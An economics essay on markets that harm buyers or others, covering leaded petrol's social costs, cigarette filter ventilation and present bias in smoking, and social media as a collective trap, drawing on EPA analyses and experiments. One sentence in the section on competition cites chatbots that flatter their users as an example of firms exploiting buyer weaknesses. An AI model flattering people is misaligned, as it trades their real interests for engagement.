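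In a later episode, drivers responded weakly to harm that fell on others. From the mid-1970s, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Lead destroys the converters, so these cars needed unleaded petrol, which was widely available. Yet a 1983 survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that owners had put leaded petrol into about 15.5% of these cars. Leaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon less. In cars with the latest converters, the damage raised hydrocarbon emissions sixfold.

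### The arithmetic for one litre

Economists' standard treatment of such cases goes back to Arthur Pigou of Cambridge, whose *The Economics of Welfare* appeared in 1920. It uses a simple sum:

social cost = private cost + harm to others

Buyers and sellers respond to the private cost. If the harm to others is large, they will buy and sell too much of the product even though each chooses sensibly.

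In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) assessed the agency's plan to cut the lead limit from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.10. To estimate the cost, they ran a computer model of American refineries at both limits and took the difference. They then estimated how far the cut would lower the lead in people's blood, and put a price on some of the illness it would prevent. The table shows their totals for 1986 divided by the 142 billion litres of leaded petrol that they expected Americans to buy that year under the old limit.

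| Effect of the extra lead in one litre | US cents, 1983 prices |
|---|---|
| Cheaper refining | −0.43 |
| Engine and exhaust wear, extra fuel | +0.78 |
| **Private cost** | **+0.35** |
| Medical care and remedial teaching for children | +0.42 |
| Illness and early death from high blood pressure in men | +4.15 |
| Other exhaust pollutants | +0.16 |
| **Harm to others** | **+4.73** |
| **Social cost** | **+5.08** |

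Some of the men in the fifth row were drivers, but nearly all the petrol lead in each man's blood came from other people's cars.

Based on production costs, leaded petrol appears to have been a poor bargain even for the motorist, but pump prices made it the cheaper choice. Unleaded cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make, while stations charged about 7 cents more for it, perhaps because they advertised cheap leaded petrol to draw customers in. A driver who bought leaded saved 1.85 cents a litre at the pump and later lost 0.78 cents a litre on spark plugs, exhausts and fuel, so she still came out about a cent a litre ahead.

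The blood-pressure figure is by far the largest in the table and the least certain. It rests on studies so new that the EPA did not rely on it in setting the limit. It also depends on valuing a life at $1 million, near the low end of the range the agency considered. Without it, the social cost falls to 0.93 cents a litre, which is still a loss. The figure for children is almost certainly too low. It includes $3,500 for each of about 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below the official danger level of the time, but nothing for children already below that level or for lasting brain damage.

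### What the lead did to children

The EPA's economists had good evidence that lead from petrol was getting into Americans' blood. Blood lead levels rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell as refiners added less lead to petrol. In other studies, researchers altered the isotopes in petrol lead so that they could recognise it in blood. Both kinds of evidence suggested that petrol supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s.

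Doctors took much longer to recognise that even small amounts of lead do harm. Before 1970 they generally worried about a child only if the child's blood contained at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre. Health authorities lowered that level to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005) pooled studies from several countries and found lower intelligence scores even among children whose levels had never exceeded 7.5. It found no safe threshold, whereas Kehoe had maintained that there was one.

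McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used that work to estimate the total loss. They started with blood-lead measurements from 11,616 American children surveyed between 1976 and 2016. No national measurements exist for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from its relationship with petrol lead up to 1993. They then multiplied the number of people at each level of exposure by the expected loss of IQ. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points because of lead, or 2.6 each on average, and that people born between 1966 and 1970 had lost 5.9 each.

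The total includes lead from paint and pipes, so petrol caused only part of it. The figures before 1976 are predictions, and they could be wrong if, for example, lead that had built up in city soil changed the relationship over time. But even half of the total would be an enormous loss. The loss also fell unevenly. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms, compared with 14.9 for white children.

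### Taxes, bargains and lawsuits

Pigou's remedy was to tax the harm. On the EPA's figures, each gram of lead did about 18 cents' worth of harm to others and saved refiners about 1.6 cents on average. A tax of 18 cents a gram would have made most lead use unprofitable at once, and so would a tax of 2.2 cents, the harm without the disputed blood-pressure estimate. Schwartz and colleagues considered such a tax, but doubted that the EPA had the legal power to impose it and thought the losses from delay would outweigh the gains from the tax.

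Coase thought that Pigou had overlooked the chance of a bargain. With lead, the people harmed could have gained by paying refiners to cut it, since in 1986 the refining cost was about $2.50 per American and the harm to others was about $28. But anyone who declined to pay would have breathed the same cleaner air as those who paid. If everyone had instead held a legal right to lead-free air, refiners would have needed permission from all 240 million Americans. Coase accepted that government regulation could well improve matters in such cases.

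Bargaining did work between refiners. From 1982 the EPA let a refinery that used less lead than the limit sell its unused allowance to one where lead was harder to replace. By the second quarter of 1984, 73% of refiners were taking part. They were few enough to find each other, and the law had defined what they were trading. But the government had to set the limit first, because the refiners had no reason to bargain on the children's behalf.

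Lawsuits are another way to make polluters pay, and some free-market writers prefer them to regulation. For a court to help, a victim has to know she is hurt, show what hurt her and identify who did it. The Bayway workers could have done all of this, but a child who lost four IQ points in 1968 could have done none of it. Nobody knew what she would otherwise have scored, her doctor would have called her blood normal, and the lead had come from thousands of cars running on several companies' petrol. Lead paint is an easier case because the paint is still on the wall. Even so, ten Californian cities and counties that sued paint makers in 2000 waited until 2019 for a $305 million settlement, four decades after the United States had banned lead paint in homes. The threat of paying damages so long afterwards does little to change what a company sells today.

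### Did wealth end it?

American regulators began limiting lead in petrol in 1973, partly to protect catalytic converters. Industries that profited from leaded petrol tried to reverse the cuts in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011). Schwartz (1994) credits the regulators' cost-benefit analysis with settling the argument over cost, leaving only the timing in dispute. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

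Defenders of markets can point out that rich countries mostly acted first. Growth pays for better refineries and for the laboratories that detect the harm, and people with more money may care more about clean air. Atieno notes that almost all low- and middle-income countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Leaded petrol was also not unique to free markets, since the last seller was Algeria's national oil company. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that the government had meant to let sales continue until the end of 2021, but stocks ran out in July.

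Still, rising wealth did not reduce exposure quickly, and it was not enough on its own. Americans grew richer for half a century while their children's exposure rose, and the worst-affected were born in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the country was richer than it had ever been. Countries also did not have to become rich before they acted. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that China and India had both stopped using leaded petrol by 2002. China's national ban came in July 2000, six months after Britain, a far richer country, ended general sales. Shanghai had switched earlier, in 1997, and the share of its children above 10 micrograms fell from 57.8% that year to 25.7% the next, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

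If wealth leads to cleaner petrol because richer people vote for limits on lead, then politics is protecting the children. Consumer choice would explain the clean-up only if richer drivers had paid extra for unleaded petrol to protect other people's children, and the 1983 survey suggests that many would not.

The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) puts the benefits of ending leaded petrol at more than 1.2 million early deaths prevented and $2.45 trillion a year. The dollar figure is about 2.5% of the world's output, which is a lot to attribute to one additive, and it comes from the organisation that led the final campaign. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

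### How common is harm like this?

Lead might be an exceptional case. To see how much damage ordinary industries do, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage from air pollution by every American industry in 2002. They modelled 10,000 sources of six pollutants. For each source, they modelled where one extra ton of a pollutant would blow and whom it would harm, and calculated the damage in dollars. They then multiplied that figure by the source's actual emissions to get its total damage.

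They compared each industry's damage with its value added, meaning its sales minus what it pays other firms for supplies. In seven industries the damage was larger:

- coal-fired power stations
- oil-fired power stations
- waste incinerators
- sewage treatment plants
- stone quarries
- marinas
- makers of petroleum and coal products

Coal power was the biggest polluter, causing damage of between 0.8 and 5.6 times its value added, depending on the assumptions. Damage across the whole market economy was $184 billion, less than 2% of national output.

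A ratio above one shows that an industry could earn a profit while doing more damage than the value it added, so profit was a poor guide to its worth. It does not show that the industry should close, because the accounts count the fumes from sewage plants but not the clean rivers, and value added leaves out consumer surplus, which for electricity is large. The low total is encouraging, but it describes an economy after three decades of clean-air laws. It also covers only air pollution, so it omits dirty water, noise and harms that involve no emissions, such as the isolation of a teenager whose friends have all moved to an app she doesn't use.

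Damage was similarly concentrated in later accounts. Peter Tschofen, Inês Azevedo and Nicholas Muller reported in 2019 that damage from fine particles in the United States had fallen by more than 20% between 2008 and 2014. Four sectors that together produced less than a fifth of national output caused about three-quarters of the remaining damage.

Carbon dioxide harms people all over the world, many of them not yet born. Muller and colleagues included it only for power stations, at $7.40 a ton. By 2023 the EPA's estimate was $190. That year, Michael Greenstone, Christian Leuz and Patricia Breuer applied that price to the direct emissions of nearly 15,000 listed companies around the world. The damage averaged about 44% of operating profit. Most of it came from energy, utilities, transport and materials, where the average company would have made a loss if it had paid for its carbon. Many firms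 in other industries could have paid for theirs with little effect on profit.

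## Cigarettes: when buyers choose against their own interests

Cigarettes, unlike leaded petrol, mostly hurt the people who buy them. The World Health Organization attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, and fewer than a quarter of the dead are non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. Smokers are in some ways well placed to choose, because they buy often, can switch brands at any shop, and have heard about the danger since the 1950s. But they learn much less from repeat purchases than candle buyers did, because lung cancer takes decades to appear, while a buyer could tell that a candle was bad the same evening.

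### What worried smokers bought

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* ran an article on smoking and lung cancer. Frightened smokers began looking for a safer cigarette, and companies offered them filters. According to *Illusion of filtration*, filter-tipped brands made up 1.4% of American sales in 1952 and more than 40% by the end of the decade. By 2021, 0.2% of cigarettes sold in the United States lacked a filter. Companies made explicit health claims for the early filter brands. Lorillard advertised the filter in its Kent cigarettes, which contained asbestos until 1956, as the greatest health protection in cigarette history.

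Some later studies did find less lung cancer among people who smoked filter cigarettes. But *Illusion of filtration* points out that these studies did not control for other design changes, such as how much tobacco each cigarette held. A cigarette with less tobacco makes less smoke whether or not it has a filter.

Health officials also hoped for a milder cigarette. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that in 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that smoke with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm. Government and industry scientists worked on reducing both. They measured tar with a machine that smoked every cigarette the same way. The standard was a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute.

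Manufacturers found they could lower the machine's reading by making tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that each puff drew in fresh air along with the smoke. If air from the holes makes up half of each puff, the machine collects 17.5 millilitres of smoke instead of 35, and the official tar figure falls by about half. A smoker who wants her usual dose of nicotine puffs differently. If she takes 50 millilitres at a time and her fingers cover some of the holes, so that only a quarter of the puff is air, she gets 37.5 millilitres of smoke, which is more than the 35 millilitres the machine drew from the old cigarette.

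Researchers call this compensatory smoking, and *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* notes that people may do it without realising. They can also inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes a day. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* cites American survey data from 2007 to 2012 in which smokers of low-tar and high-tar brands had similar levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. According to *Protecting public health and the environment*, filters may encourage people to smoke more by making the smoke less irritating.

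*Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* describes how companies aimed "light" brands at smokers who worried about their health and presented them as an alternative to quitting. Smokers who switched to lights but would otherwise have quit were worse off. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had known this and had deceived the public. Competition would have pushed them the same way even if they had been sincere. Smokers could taste a milder smoke and compare tar figures, but they could not tell what reached their lungs. A company that left the ventilation holes out of its filters would have had a higher tar figure and lost its most health-conscious customers.

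Regulators who relied on the machine made the same mistake. The European Union limits a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and ventilation holes are one of the main ways manufacturers comply. The United States banned the word "light" from packets in 2010, but companies kept selling the cigarettes and used colours to tell them apart.

### Wants that people would rather not have

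Better information would correct misleading tar figures, but many people smoke knowing that it is dangerous. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1990 that American smokers put their chance of lung cancer at about 37%, when the best estimates were between 5% and 10%. If smokers overestimate the risk and smoke anyway, perhaps they enjoy smoking enough to accept it, as an economist who infers people's interests from what they buy would have to conclude.

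Galbraith attacked this kind of inference in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, we should applaud any effort to find the goods that quiet them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought advertising put a whole economy in this position. Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that a learned want, such as the love of novels, is no less valuable for being learned.

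Cigarettes fit Galbraith's account better than silk shirts do, since each cigarette helps maintain the craving that the next one relieves. Hayek's reply leaves out how people feel about the wants they acquire. Someone who has learned to love novels is usually glad of it, whereas most smokers say they would like to be rid of the craving. I think a person's wish to be rid of a want is a better reason to distrust it than its origin. A want that someone would rather not have is poor evidence of her welfare, even if no advertiser created it.

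Free-market critics also complained that Galbraith's theory was untestable. *From Galbraith to Economic Freedom*, published by the IEA, a London think tank, objects that the theory yields no predictions that anyone has tested and found correct. Economists who study addiction have done better by this standard, although their two leading theories are hard to tell apart.

### The rational addict and the smoker who will quit tomorrow

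In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts plan ahead. In their model, every cigarette adds to a stock of addiction. A larger stock makes the smoker's life worse on average, but it also makes her next cigarette more valuable to her. She knows all this, and smokes only if the pleasure outweighs the later harm. A cigarette tax can then only hurt her, because if she would be better off smoking less, she would already have cut down.

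The model predicts that smokers will respond to future prices, since a cigarette today makes them want more tomorrow. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, tested this with monthly data from American states that had passed a cigarette tax rise but not yet imposed it. They found that smokers did look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, however, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

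But a smoker can look ahead and still fail to carry out her plans. Gruber and Köszegi kept most of the earlier model and changed how the smoker weighs time, using a formula from earlier work on self-control:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good today is for her, u₁ how good tomorrow is, and so on. Ordinary impatience is represented by δ, usually a little below 1, which reduces the weight she gives each day slightly more than the day before. β reduces the weight of every future day by the same proportion, so it matters only when she compares the present with the future. If β is 1, she is Becker and Murphy's rational addict. If β is less than 1, she is present-biased, so she is patient when choosing between next Monday and next Tuesday but impatient again when Monday comes.

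Suppose a smoker feels 60 points of misery on the day she quits and gains 100 points of better health later. Each day she delays reduces the health benefit by 0.01 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ be 1.

| Plan | Present-biased smoker (β = 0.5) | Rational addict (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quit today | −60 + 0.5 × 100 = −10 | −60 + 100 = 40 |
| Quit tomorrow | 0.5 × (−60 + 99.99) ≈ 20 | −60 + 99.99 = 39.99 |
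| Never quit | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the rational addict, who quits today, the present-biased smoker sincerely plans to quit tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the misery of quitting is immediate, so she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. Each delay does her little harm, but after ten years she has lost 36.5 points.

If she is naive about this, she will keep believing that she will quit tomorrow, but if she understands herself, she will want something that forces her to quit. A fine of more than 30 points for smoking tomorrow would make her quit then, even if she could still tell herself that she would quit the day after. She would agree to the fine today, because quitting tomorrow is worth 20 points to her and never quitting is worth nothing.

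A cigarette tax works somewhat like this fine, so it can make a smoker better off by her own standards. In Becker and Murphy's model, only the harm that smoking does to other people justifies a tax, and most estimates of that harm were below existing American taxes. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, put the harm to the smoker herself at more than $35 a packet in lost years of life. They report that with even modest present bias, the best tax would be well over $1 a packet higher.

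Smokers buy less when prices rise under either theory, so sales figures cannot easily show which is right. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021) built a model similar to Gruber and Köszegi's and found that the equation they would fit to the data was indistinguishable from the rational-addiction model's. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence other than purchases.

### Regrets, deposits and taxes

The simplest evidence comes from asking smokers. In 2004 Geoffrey Fong and colleagues published a survey of more than 8,000 smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. About nine in ten agreed that they would not have started if they could live their lives over again. But expressing regret is easy, and smokers may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear. A person who regrets starting at fifteen can also be right to keep smoking at fifty, given her addiction.

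Smokers' failed predictions about quitting are harder to explain away. Gruber and Mullainathan report that 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Heavy smokers' expectations did not predict who would quit. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue.

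If some smokers know they lack self-control, they should be willing to pay for help. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested this on the Philippine island of Mindanao with 2,000 smokers whom a bank's staff had approached in the street. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Customers could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. They then took a urine test for nicotine and got all their money back if they passed. If they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

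Of the smokers offered an account, 83, or 11%, opened one, though a rational addict would have no use for it. On average they deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. After a year, the researchers gave everyone a surprise test with no money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the account were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, of whom roughly 9% to 15% passed, depending on how one counts people who missed the test.

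This is good evidence that present bias exists and weaker evidence that the contract overcomes it. The smallest estimate implies about 27 extra non-smokers among the 781, but only 21 account holders passed the later test. At least some of the measured effect must therefore come from chance or from people who quit after hearing the offer and turning it down. About two-thirds of those who signed up failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Present bias was probably also more common than the 11% sign-up rate suggests, because smokers unaware of their own bias would see no need for a contract. Before the offer, 73% of this group said they wanted to stop some day, and 18% wanted to stop now.

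Gruber and Mullainathan studied how cigarette taxes affect smokers' happiness, using national surveys from the United States (1973–1998) and Canada (1985–1998) that asked people how happy they were. A tax changes who smokes, so they predicted how likely each person was to smoke from details such as age, education and income, instead of comparing smokers with non-smokers directly. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier, relative to everyone else, after their state or province raised its tax.

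People predicted to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, each extra cent of tax was associated with a fall of 0.156 percentage points in the share of them who called themselves "not too happy". In Canada, the fall was 0.048 points for each cent. Taxes on beer, petrol and general sales had no similar effect, so the way governments spent the money does not seem to explain the result.

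The estimated effect is suspiciously large. By the study's estimates, a 10-cent rise in price would cut American smoking by about 6%, and the same rise in tax would remove about a tenth of the unhappiness among smokers. A 50-cent tax would raise a predicted smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. It seems more likely that something else was also improving the lives of the less educated people whom the method counts as smokers, although the result held after controlling for unemployment and for separate trends in each state. I would take the study as moderate evidence that taxes do not make smokers unhappier on the whole, but I would not rely on its figures. Even if the average smoker gains, those who fail to quit pay more for every packet.

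### How often people choose what they expect to make them happy

Smoking might be a special case. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 Americans about choices in general, using pairs of options. The respondents included patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national telephone sample and Cornell students. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and also which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

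The option people said they would choose was also the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The two answers agreed in 95% of cases when students chose between an apple and an orange, and the disagreements were mostly about larger matters. Whenever one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. Among students with a view on which career would make them happier, 35% expected to be happier following their interests but would choose the more practical career, and only 3% did the reverse.

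These findings give some support to defenders of consumer choice. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what people chose. When people chose the option they expected to make them less happy, they often had a reason, such as a sense of purpose, their family's happiness, control over their lives or social status. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake. A student who picks the practical career to support her parents, expecting to be less happy, has not necessarily misjudged her interests.

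The researchers also asked some respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from the one they thought they would choose. In those cases, respondents resemble the smoker who wishes she could quit. But all the choices were hypothetical, and respondents were guessing what would make them happy. If they guessed wrong, even the 83% would overstate how well people choose. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes a follow-up on real decisions, in which the team surveyed medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. Factors like prestige again had different weights in the students' rankings than in their expected happiness.

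### Why competition finds the weak spots

Even if people choose reasonably well in most situations, sellers can profit from the situations in which they don't. The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition makes this inevitable. They compared markets to supermarket checkouts, where the queues are all about the same length because shoppers join any queue that looks shorter. Similarly, if buyers have a weakness that can be exploited for profit, some firm will exploit it. Their example was Cinnabon, which sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where passers-by can smell them baking. They argued that if Cinnabon's founders had not thought of this, someone else would have.

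On this account, manipulation does not require bad people. A scrupulous tobacco company in 1960 could have refused to reassure smokers, but its rivals would have taken its customers. The same reasoning applies to apps that people find hard to stop using and chatbots that flatter them.

The flaw in the argument is that if every profitable opening fills up, so do the openings for firms that protect people from their weaknesses. Dean Karlan, one of the researchers in the Philippine trial, for example, was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online. The outcome depends on which business is more profitable. People who lack self-control will pay for protection if they know about the problem, but otherwise they will pay only for the temptation.

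Firms that sell protection against temptation can also profit from buyers who overestimate their self-control. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members of American health clubs who paid by the month went so rarely that each visit cost them about $17, when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. The Philippine bank gave forfeited deposits to charity, but a firm that kept them would earn most from customers who failed to quit.

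### Safer nicotine

The best reply to Akerlof and Shiller is that the market eventually produced something much safer than a cigarette. A Swedish company developed nicotine gum around 1970. Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist who smoked heavily, invented the modern e-cigarette in 2003. It heats a liquid containing nicotine instead of burning tobacco, so the user avoids most of the tar and carbon monoxide. A 2022 review for the British government concluded that vaping carries a small fraction of the health risks of smoking in the short and medium term. The long-term risks are less certain because nobody has yet vaped for fifty years.

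E-cigarettes also help people quit smoking. The 2025 Cochrane review, which combines the results of randomised trials, found high-certainty evidence that about four more people in every hundred quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with patches or gum. In a British trial that Peter Hajek and colleagues published in 2019, 18% of smokers given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, against 9.9% of those given other nicotine products. But 80% of those who had quit with e-cigarettes were still vaping. They had avoided most of the danger of smoking but still craved nicotine, which benefits the companies that sell it.

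Governments have sometimes protected cigarettes from competing products. The European Union bans snus, a tobacco pouch that users hold under the lip, everywhere except Sweden, where it has largely replaced smoking among men. India bans e-cigarettes but allows ordinary cigarettes. Abigail Friedman and colleagues found that cigarette sales rose when American states and cities restricted flavoured e-cigarettes.

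Sellers of e-cigarettes also found customers who had never smoked. In 2019, after Juul had made vaping fashionable, 27.5% of American high-school students said in a government survey that they had vaped in the past month. By 2024, after stricter rules and a fall in Juul's popularity, the figure was 7.8%. Britain allowed e-cigarettes and promoted them to smokers, while taxing cigarettes heavily and banning almost all tobacco advertising. By 2024 it had more adult vapers than smokers, about 5.4 million to 4.9 million. Smokers' own choices produced much of that change, but only after e-cigarettes, the safer product, had become cheaper and easier to advertise than cigarettes.

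## Social media: when each person joins because the others have

Someone who quits a social media app may lose touch with friends who still use it, which gives her a reason to stay even if she would prefer that nobody had it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "product market trap" for a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, although they would prefer it not to exist. The paper cites an estimate that 5.24 billion people used social media in late 2025, typically for more than two hours a day. If many of those people are in a trap, their use is poor evidence that the apps benefit them.

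### How people come to use an app they would rather not have

Suppose Mia has 100 classmates and a free app reaches her school. She would find it a waste of her evenings, and using it alone would leave her £30 a month worse off than if the app did not exist. Each classmate who joins makes using the app 10p a month better for her, because there are more people to talk to. But each one also makes staying off it 60p a month worse, because jokes and party plans move to the app. The table shows how much better or worse off she is than if the app did not exist.

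| Classmates on the app | If Mia stays out | If Mia joins | Her choice | Most she would pay to keep her account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | −£30 | Stay out | – |
| 40 | −£24 | −£26 | Stay out | – |
| 60 | −£36 | −£24 | Join | £12 |
| 80 | −£48 | −£22 | Join | £26 |
| 100 | −£60 | −£20 | Join | £40 |

The first pupils to join are those who enjoy the app even when it is nearly empty, and they may gain from it. Mia joins once 43 of her classmates have. When everyone is on it, she would pay up to £40 a month to keep her account. An economist who measured consumer surplus in the usual way would count that as a gain of £40, but Mia is £20 worse off than before the app arrived. Her willingness to pay also includes the £60 that staying out would cost her:

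willingness to pay = gain from the app's existence + cost of staying out while others are in

£40 = −£20 + £60

Mia has judged her interests perfectly and can close her account whenever she likes, but the condition about harm to others fails because each pupil who joins hurts those who stay out. This harm also brings in users, whereas leaded petrol did not turn the non-buyers it hurt into customers. A social media firm can therefore grow by making life worse for people without accounts. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from these people and that X hides full threads from them. The same logic may apply to luxury goods that people buy to keep up with their neighbours.

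### The price of leaving alone

Economists usually value free services by asking how much people would need to be paid to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did this in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019) to count benefits that national income statistics miss because the services have no price. In 2017 the median American in their surveys wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $3,600 to go without digital maps and $320 to go without social media.

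Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the researchers enforced some of the Facebook ones and paid the participants. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In a Dutch laboratory, the median student wanted more than €500 to give up WhatsApp for a month.

All these sums are for giving up a service while everyone else stays on it. A student who gives up WhatsApp while her friends keep it can no longer join their group chats, so her price reflects being left out as well as losing any pleasure she takes in the service. Researchers can't tell from the answers how much of the price comes from each.

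### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American college students through the survey company College Pulse. Their final sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who answered three sets of questions about closing their accounts for four weeks.

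The first set of questions measured how much a student would need to be paid to leave the platform by herself. A computer offered her a random sum of up to $200. If she refused, it offered more, and if she accepted, it offered less, until it had narrowed her price to a range of $20. The researchers said they would pick one student at each university and draw another random sum. If that sum was above the student's price, she would receive it for leaving. Asking for more than her true price could not raise the payment, and it might make her miss an offer she would have wanted to accept.

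In the second set, she named her price again, this time assuming that the researchers had also asked all other participating students at her university to leave for money. In the third, she chose for all participating students, including herself. She first said whether she would prefer that everyone leave or everyone stay, with no payment to her. If she wanted everyone to leave, she then answered questions about how much money she would give up to make it happen. The others would receive just enough to compensate them, so she did not have to worry about hurting them. If she went back to the app early, the break would end for everyone.

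| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted once others had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

On the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 to its average user over four weeks, but that user would have paid $24 for everyone, including herself, to be off it. The result for Instagram is much weaker. The median Instagram user valued Instagram's existence at $10, while the median TikTok user valued TikTok's at minus $10, and only 25 non-users of Instagram took part.

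The TikTok averages can be arranged as a payoff table in which a campus without TikTok counts as zero. The average user gets −$24 by staying. Based on the first answer, leaving alone would make her $55 worse off, for a payoff of −$79.

| | Everyone else leaves | Everyone else stays |
|---|---|---|
| **She leaves** | $0 | −$79 |
| **She stays** | $39 | −$24 |

The average TikTok user does better by staying, whatever the others do, yet all the users would do better if they all left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a harder problem than Mia's, because Mia would gladly close her account for good if all her classmates closed theirs, while the average TikTok user would want to go back. The app would be worth $39 to her on a campus that had given it up. An agreement to leave would therefore break down unless somebody enforced it. The $39 may be misleading, though, because the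 rest of the world would still be on TikTok, and some students may enjoy being among the few on campus with access to it.

### Objections to the experiment

No mass exit took place. The researchers had promised one only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and College Pulse's panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Participants in the Instagram part put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the offer seriously. Still, each student had only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome for her university, so she risked almost nothing by exaggerating her dislike of the app. We also don't know whether students would have enjoyed four weeks without the app.

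Many users also refused to take part, including 43% of those on TikTok and 54% of those on Instagram. Some worried about privacy, but others didn't want to miss out, and they probably value the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still high for a product that people choose freely.

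Another possibility is that students like voting against technology companies. To check, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps, which people use for reasons other than a fear of missing out. On average these students wanted the apps to exist, and only 5% preferred a world without them. But maps were also worth significantly less to them in the third set of questions than in the first. Part of the fall in Instagram's value therefore probably comes from a general dislike of big technology companies or of phones, although Instagram's value fell significantly more.

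The answers don't always match, either. Among TikTok users, 60% would have preferred everyone on campus to leave the app for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some people would like a shared break from an app but would not want to lose it for good. Among Instagram users, fewer preferred the four-week break (46%) than a world without the app (57%).

Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media with partners such as retailers. If traps are common, firms like this should find customers, as stickK did among people who wanted help with self-control. No one knows whether many people will sign up.

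These objections weaken the dollar figures more than they weaken the main point. Even if the true average for TikTok were slightly above zero, it would be far below the $55 that the usual method gives.

### What happened to people who left

Other researchers have paid people to leave. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott (who also ran the light-bulb experiments), Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited Facebook users through advertisements on the site and asked how much they would need to be paid to stay off it for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then took about 1,700 people who would accept $102 and paid a random group of them to stay off Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections.

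People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television and seeing friends and family, and they knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The researchers put this at a quarter to two-fifths of the typical benefit of psychological treatments such as therapy or self-help courses. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and wanted less money to leave again.

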